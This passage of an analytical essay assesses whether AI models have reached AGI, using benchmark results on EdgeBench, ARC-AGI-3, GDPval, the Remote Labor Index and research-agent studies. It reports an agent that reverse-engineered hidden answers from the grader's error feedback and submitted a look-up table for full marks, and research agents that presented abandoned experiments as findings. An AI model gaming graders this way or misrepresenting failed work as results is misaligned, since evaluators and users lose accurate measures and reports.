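The left side is the ratio of points gained to points still attainable. If β is 1, doubling the time doubles this ratio. Starting from half the ceiling, three doublings raise the score to two thirds, then four fifths, then eight ninths of the ceiling, so each doubling takes more time and adds less than the one before.

The researchers propose that this shape arises because solved parts of a task help with unsolved ones. For example, a program has to run before anyone can debug it. Progress is therefore slow both when the agent has solved little and when little remains. It depends on the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty multiplies the search required.

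The curve fitted the averages closely (R² = 0.998). When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining scores with a typical error of less than one point.

| Model | Score after 2 hours | Score after 12 hours | Fitted ceiling | Time to half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 hours |
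| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 hours |

The ceilings range from 0.34 to 0.63 of full marks (100 points). Taken literally, a ceiling below 1 means that no amount of extra time would earn full marks. Opus 4.8's fitted curve implies that running ten times as long, for 120 hours, would add only about three points. By contrast, the formula for repeated attempts implies that, with enough attempts, success approaches certainty on any task where the chance of success is above zero. A ceiling below full marks would make sense if the agent had no chance at some parts of the tasks, and premise 1 would then fail.

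The ceilings are much less certain than the close fit suggests. GLM-5.1 has the highest ceiling, but after 12 hours it ranked fourth and had reached only 59% of that ceiling. On its fitted curve, it would take about six weeks to reach 90%, and nobody ran it for nearly that long. Some runs lasted 28 or 72 hours and followed the same type of curve, but they covered fewer tasks and models. Deyao Zhu and colleagues warn that the ceiling isn't necessarily an absolute limit, since longer work might open up new ways to make progress.

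Full marks are also a very high standard. The researchers chose tasks on which no current agent could get a perfect score, and many have no known best answer, so skilled people might level off below 100 too. Opus 4.8's ceiling of 55 doesn't mean it can do 55% of jobs. All five models are also older than Astra.

The experiments show that a model with fixed weights can learn from experience. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after one continuous 12-hour run. The best of six two-hour runs, each starting from scratch, averaged 36.1. Both approaches used the same total time, so the difference came from building on earlier work rather than from having more attempts.

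Written notes may preserve much of this benefit. In another comparison, on 14 tasks, the harness started a fresh agent at least every two hours, and each new agent had the same files and read a progress log from the previous one. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with this arrangement and 42.6 in one continuing session. Results varied a lot between tasks, so this is weak evidence that notes are better, but relying on them clearly didn't cause a large drop in the average score. A longer context still helped Opus 4.8, which scored 4.4 points more after 12 hours with a million-token context than with 200,000 tokens, even though it could keep files in both cases.

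These results are less encouraging for office work, because the judge gave far more feedback than most employers would. On one task, reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions. Only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point.

The table also shows why training environments matter, since switching to a newer model can improve results more than giving an old one several extra hours. GPT-5.5 scored slightly more after two hours than GPT-5.4 did after six (36.8 against 36.5). On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, the researchers estimate that the best models' two-hour gains doubled about every three months across releases.

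### ARC-AGI-3 and the notebook

ARC-AGI-3 tests how much of an agent's ability comes from the model. It is a set of simple visual games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the player clears and how many actions it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

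The first, the Standard harness, shows the model its past moves and any notes it included in its replies. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move and drops the oldest turns when the history becomes too long. The second, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap was almost as large when both harnesses used the maximum setting (62.7% and 98.6%).

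TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the harness and notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". This suggests that keeping the reasoning is only part of the explanation, since a model that hardly reasons has little reasoning to keep. The model matters too, because on the same Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

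OpenAI's case for counting the Adapter's help as the model's own predates Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising old turns raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without these features, the model had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. A human player remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, so the comparison is arguably unfair if the harness deletes the model's reasoning.

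ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs and lets it decide what to write down. It thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions, and it wants a common set-up for comparing models from different companies. This argument has some merit, since a good accountant handing over to a colleague writes down what the colleague will need. If a model leaves essential facts out of its notes, the Adapter may mask a weakness that would matter in June.

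Lencevicius changed the harness one feature at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games.

| What happens to old turns | Does the prompt invite notes? | Does the harness keep private reasoning? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness drops them | Yes | No | 9 |
| The harness summarises them | Yes | No | 63 |
| The harness summarises them | No | No | 36 |
| The harness summarises them | No | Yes | 72 |

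Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap without preserving any private reasoning. If that result is right, most of the Adapter's advantage would come from ordinary record-keeping. But each mean includes only one counted run per game, and two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 18 and 58. Lencevicius also chose games with a large known gap, and says the findings are not very firm.

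An accountant who keeps a notebook gets the credit for work she does with its help. In a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down every address he needs. OpenAI's engineers built the Adapter, but it is similar to these notebooks because Astra wrote everything important in it. It contains no information about any game and gives Astra back its own thoughts.

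At the other extreme, the environment contains the answer. While developing EdgeBench, the ByteDance researchers saw an agent recover the hidden answers in a task to predict how fluid flows past a cylinder. The judge reported the size of each error, and the agent treated these reports as equations, which it used to reconstruct the answers over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted them as a look-up table and got full marks. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165 out of 1. The researchers revised or removed the tasks that agents could exploit in such ways.

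To decide whether help counts as part of an intelligent agent, it is more useful to ask whether it would work on the next task than who wrote it. This agent made its own table, but the table would be useless for a different cylinder. The Adapter works for every game. By this test, a general memory system can count as part of the agent, but a harness with hints for one company's accounts can't.

ARC Prize draws a similar line. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, keeps scores from specialised harnesses off the official leaderboard. It also expects the best general ideas to be built into commercial products. Chain of thought, for example, began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1, so what counts as part of "the model" may change over time.

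The case for crediting the model would be stronger if it could build its own harness. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write complete harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, play five games with them and revise them twice. Across 27 attempts, scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Even after a strong result, a revision could fail on other games or break something that had worked. Some models can build a good harness, but a firm couldn't yet rely on them to improve it.

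The argument establishes at most that a system, rather than the model alone, is AGI, because premise 5 is about a system that does the work. Customers also give jobs to systems rather than to bare weights. Calling the model AGI is acceptable shorthand if the rest of the system is general and supplies no competence of its own, but it is misleading if a person, a stronger model or a harness built for one job did the difficult part.

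ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, even with the Adapter. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and this is impressive evidence of fast learning. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player finishes each in hours at most. An assistant at work has to learn from a finance director who changes her mind and from mistakes that are discovered months later.

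### Whether practised skills transfer

If a model's skills carry over to jobs it has never practised, a good working environment may be all it needs. Otherwise, developers have to build a training environment for each kind of work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues for the second view. The paper disputes the idea that automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence, but much of its reasoning also applies to premises 1 and 4.

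Reed thinks models become good at what they get to practise. He points out that a model can outscore graduates of a leading law school on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, which says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure. He thinks coding is unusual because the internet holds huge amounts of actual code. For most other jobs it holds advice and commentary, and training on that is like teaching a chess program from articles about chess instead of games. Accounting textbooks are common, for example, but few firms publish everything an accountant did during a month-end close.

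Simulations might fill the gap, but Reed doubts that developers can score them well enough. He notes that project maintainers would reject almost half the software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. A simulation of closing the books would have the same problem if it rewarded any set of accounts that balanced.

Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks. He wrote in May, before Astra. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against him, because ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games. The results are not decisive, since practice on the public games or similar puzzles could have helped.

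The EdgeBench results support both sides. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a short announcement of the study, says that its team built over 90% of the tasks from scratch, so the models are unlikely to have practised those exact tasks. They still averaged between 37 and 47 on professional knowledge work. But all five models scored highest on software, which developers have trained them on heavily. The gaps between models also varied by field. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 10 points behind Opus 4.8 on knowledge work and 41 behind on formal mathematics. That looks more like a difference in practice than in one general ability, but the comparison is rough because the marking varies between fields.

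Researchers could test skill transfer directly by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one practised month-end closes, and then comparing them on a related task, such as insurance claims. None of these results comes from such a test. If skills transferred poorly, a firm with an unusual job would have to let a developer learn from records of its work, and then wait for the next model.

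## How models perform on whole jobs

Researchers have also tested models on ordinary paid work, ranging from single documents with a complete brief to six-day research projects. Models generally do worse as the work gets messier. None of these tests gives a model a whole job for months with the very large compute budget that the intelligence-complete argument allows.

### Documents written from a full brief

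OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or report. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the model's version with the professional's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. That model is now old, and current ones would almost certainly do better.

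More compute helped on a small scale. Both o3 and GPT-5 scored higher when they reasoned for longer. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work raised its win rate by 5 percentage points and increased how often it looked at images of its finished files from 15% of cases to 97%. This supports premise 2, because the model could already find many of its formatting errors but hadn't looked for them. However, Patwardhan and colleagues tried at most four attempts per task.

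The tasks also included everything the model needed to know, and performance fell when some of that context was removed. They left out work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. For example, an accounting task might be to explain a rise in travel spending from a folder that already contains the right invoices, but it wouldn't include getting the sales team to send a missing one.

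A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A report with ugly slides and a report with invented figures each count as one loss, although the finance director would mind the invented figures far more.

### Work across several programs

Three other tests use automatic checks instead of expert opinion. More than 250 industry experts helped prepare *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which has over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work. In June, agents fully passed less than 1% of the tasks in its hardest tier on average. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it in late November, completing 45.9% of the tasks and scoring 77.4% with partial credit.

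That run took 157 hours and 10.2 million output tokens. If these are totals for all 122 tasks, as they appear to be, the average task took 77 minutes and 84,000 tokens, far less than the budgets in the intelligence-complete argument. Claude Opus 5.5 used four times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra for almost the same pass rate (43.4% against 42.6%). Token counts alone therefore explain little of the difference between models. This isn't evidence against premise 2, which is about giving one model more compute.

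Each task comes with a prepared workspace, and a program compares the result with a hidden reference answer, so every task needs an answer that can be marked automatically. For example, one of the two legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register. A lawyer's advice on whether to settle a case would be much harder to mark this way.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests models on long workflows carried out mainly through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), it has 108 workflows, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. The test supplies the files and imitation websites, and another model plays the user when the agent needs information or permission. An automatic evaluator scores the result. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 as the best model at completing whole workflows within 500 steps. It completed 44.3% at its maximum reasoning setting and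 36.9% at its "high" setting, so extra reasoning let it complete about a fifth more workflows.

Partial credit makes a large difference here too. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its larger model completed 21.2% of the workflows but scored 53.3% with credit for intermediate steps. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for Astra is so far above the listed full-completion scores that it probably includes partial credit.

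The month-end close shows why the two measures differ. An agent with a 90% chance of reconciling each of thirty accounts would score 90% on average with partial credit. If its errors were independent, it would get all thirty right only 4% of the time.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests the routine work that office staff do across several programs. One task might involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to find the right software interfaces, follow a policy document and ignore misleading records. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right systems. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells automation software, and based the tasks on patterns of work from its platform. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a small open model, describes a 600-task version of the benchmark that removes the credit a model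 could earn by doing nothing.

The best models scored below 10% on AutomationBench in April, and OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra in September. This fast progress gives some reason to expect the remaining failures to disappear soon, but it counts against the claim that AGI is already here, because most of the improvement seems to have required new models.

### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 whole projects, most of which came from experienced freelancers. They include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A model gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work.

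In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%.

The budget had also grown from the original limit of $30 per project, as given on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The July runs allowed up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Even $150 is about a quarter of the $633 that the average project cost when a person did it. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Models, budgets and harnesses all changed between the two dates, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

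The index covers more of a job than the other tests do, but it excludes projects that involve dealing with the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass every project and still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they left out.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at most 35% of the work the judge accepted met the human standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was malformed. To notice this, the judge would have needed to open the 3D file in the right program, and current models are still poor at operating such programs.

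This is a serious problem for premise 2, because a judge like this might well pick a fake that looks good from many attempts. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it may still be useful for picking the better of two attempts, even if it can't detect when the work is finished.

METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that work which takes people longer is harder for models, but models' success on the freelance projects didn't fall as the projects took people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Premise 1 is false if a model has no chance of completing short tasks like these, but nobody has published the results of a few hundred attempts at each.

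### Why the scores differ

| Test | Who supplies the context | Who judges | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | The prompt, with reference files | Experts who see unlabelled versions | Work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% in 2025 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | A prepared workspace | A program with a hidden reference | A fully correct result | 45.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A prepared desktop and a simulated user | An automatic evaluator | A fully completed workflow | 44.3% |
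| AutomationBench | Simulated business software and policy documents | A program that checks the final data | The right data in the right systems | 41.4%, by OpenAI's account |
| Remote Labor Index | The client's brief and files | Three people | Work that a client would accept | 15.8% |

The first four scores are close mostly by coincidence. The difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is more informative because their first results came out only weeks apart in autumn 2025, with best scores of 47.6% and 2.5%.

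Much of that difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas the freelance projects include a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. A model can check a report by rereading it, but checking an animation requires watching it and hearing whether the voice matches the pictures. Freelance projects also tend to contain more files, and one corrupt or missing file can make the whole delivery unacceptable. In the first round of the index, evaluators found incomplete work in 36% of deliveries and corrupted files in 18%.

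Scores also depend on the harness. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in building financial models, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. These low scores are relevant because financial modelling is close to what the accountant does, but a single score for Astra would be misleading when the harness can double it.

The choice of tasks affects scores too. Researchers who want a benchmark to stay useful have a reason to prefer tasks that current models fail, so a low score on such a test doesn't mean that models fail at the same share of all office work. A defender of the argument can therefore fairly object to reading 15.8% as the share of remote work that AI can do. GDPval was closer to a survey of occupations, though it had only thirty tasks for each.

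In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and *APEX-Agents* (2026), which has 480 tasks prepared by bankers, consultants and lawyers. They concluded that the tasks in all three were so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over an entire digital profession. An accountant, for example, often has to notice that something needs doing before anyone has written a brief for it.

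Some newer tests resemble jobs more closely. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links professional assignments so that experience from one can help with the next. It also describes ClawMark, a test in which an agent works over several simulated days while the systems around it change.

### Six days of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents most of a researcher's job. They asked the agents to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for experiments, web access and its own subagents.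 The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one fault in the harness. Nine of eleven collaborators on the project had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both authors rejected the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had begun with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out the main weaknesses, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they exceeded its nine-page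 limit, though many human papers also fail there.

A shortage of compute is unlikely to explain these failures. Each agent spent less than half of its model-use budget, although it could see how much was left and had been told to use it. A larger budget wouldn't help an agent that abandons a promising idea after one small experiment.

A defender of premise 3 could reply that a better harness would assign each idea to a separate subagent and stop the subagents from giving up early. Kirgis and colleagues tried a mild version of this by telling the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent considered the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed too soon. A stricter rule might work, but if a person has to design the research schedule for each new project, that person is supplying some of the judgement that premise 4 requires from the model.

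The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results in a further run on one paper, using its usual harness, so the problem isn't unique to Opus 4.8. Both models are older than Astra.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have fewer reasons than most firms to delay using agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term to mean a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

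By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of compute a day on agents at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The research organisation got 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, so OpenAI is evidently willing to spend a professional's annual salary on agents for one person.

People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A person could intervene by supplying a missing password or the idea that solved the problem. Premise 4 allows ordinary help such as a password, but it may not allow help such as the idea, and the published rate doesn't separate the two.

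Anthropic reported in September that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution because the AI judge for the freelance projects overrated the newest models most. Even if the figure is right, it measures a share of the work rather than of the jobs, so Claude could lead a quarter of every researcher's tasks without being able to replace any of them.

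### What has happened to output

Some of the best field evidence from outside the AI companies comes from programming. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

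These counts of code don't include other work that a release depends on, such as deciding what users need, reviewing the changes and taking responsibility for shipping them. Releases may have risen only slightly because firms haven't let agents do this work, even if agents are able to. Another possible explanation is that the agents' code needs so much correction that reviewers can't keep up. Projects such as the Bun port show that agents can sometimes contribute most of a very large release, though Bun's creator spent days supervising them.

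The evidence from freelance work is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Clients apparently still pay people for a good deal of work that involves AI. But both companies would benefit from the impression that AI and freelancers can prosper together, and demand for freelancers doesn't directly measure what a model could do alone.

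### Slow adoption or missing ability

Models have taken over few whole jobs, which may seem strange if they are as capable as the argument claims. One explanation is slow adoption. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because firms also had to change their rules and habits. If firms just haven't given models the logins and authority they need to close the books, for example, that doesn't refute the intelligence-complete argument, which is about what a model could do. The other explanation is that models lack abilities the jobs require, in which case at least one of the argument's first four premises is false.

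Slow adoption can't explain a failed benchmark, because the model is given the work directly. For the freelance projects, Fable 5 had the brief, the files, more than thirty professional programs and up to a day to work, and people still rejected 84% of what it delivered. The two research agents had even more freedom. OpenAI's researchers use agents every day, but people still have to intervene in much of the longer work. At the budgets researchers have tried, the models clearly lack some of the abilities that whole jobs require.

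Slow adoption probably explains part of what remains, such as why firms still have people write documents that a model could write equally well. But slow adoption and missing abilities overlap as explanations. According to *READY or Not* (2026), tests of professional work mainly measure whether the work gets done and how well, not whether a firm can rely on the system in operation. A firm that refuses to use an agent because the agent's errors are unpredictable looks like a slow adopter, but it is refusing because the agent lacks an ability the firm needs.

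None of this shows that the abilities would still be missing at a much larger budget. The most useful experiment would keep the model and harness fixed and change only the budget. Fable 5 could attempt all 240 freelance projects with limits of $150, $1,500 and $15,000 each, for at most about $4 million in total. It would submit one piece of work per project at each limit, so the judges wouldn't have to sort through hundreds of attempts. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes in the original study, so using three judges per project would take about 137 hours of work at each limit.

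If the pass rate rose from 15.8% to 80%, a larger budget would have fixed most of the failures at $150, and premise 2 would look much stronger. If it levelled off at 25%, a defender of the argument would have to explain why a hundred times as much compute helped so little. The judges could then examine a sample of the attempts the system discarded. If some were acceptable, that would mean the model can do those projects but can't recognise when it has succeeded. If none were, premise 1 would be in doubt for those projects. The Center for AI Safety says it plans to study the effect of larger budgets more carefully.

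Records from firms that already use agents heavily could also help. OpenAI, for example, could sort its researchers' interventions by what the researchers supplied. If they mostly supplied permissions or facts the agents couldn't find, better access would remove the need for those interventions, and the agents' dependence on people would be largely a problem of adoption. If they were mainly correcting the agents' judgement or telling them which idea to try next, better access wouldn't reduce that dependence.

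A firm could test both ability and learning by giving one unchanged model the accountant's job for six months, with full access and a generous budget. The finance director would answer questions an employee might ask but wouldn't correct the work, and auditors would compare the model's books with an accountant's without knowing which were which. If the model failed, slow adoption would be an unlikely explanation. If it succeeded at a cost of $100,000 a month, it would have done one knowledge worker's job, even though few firms would pay that much.
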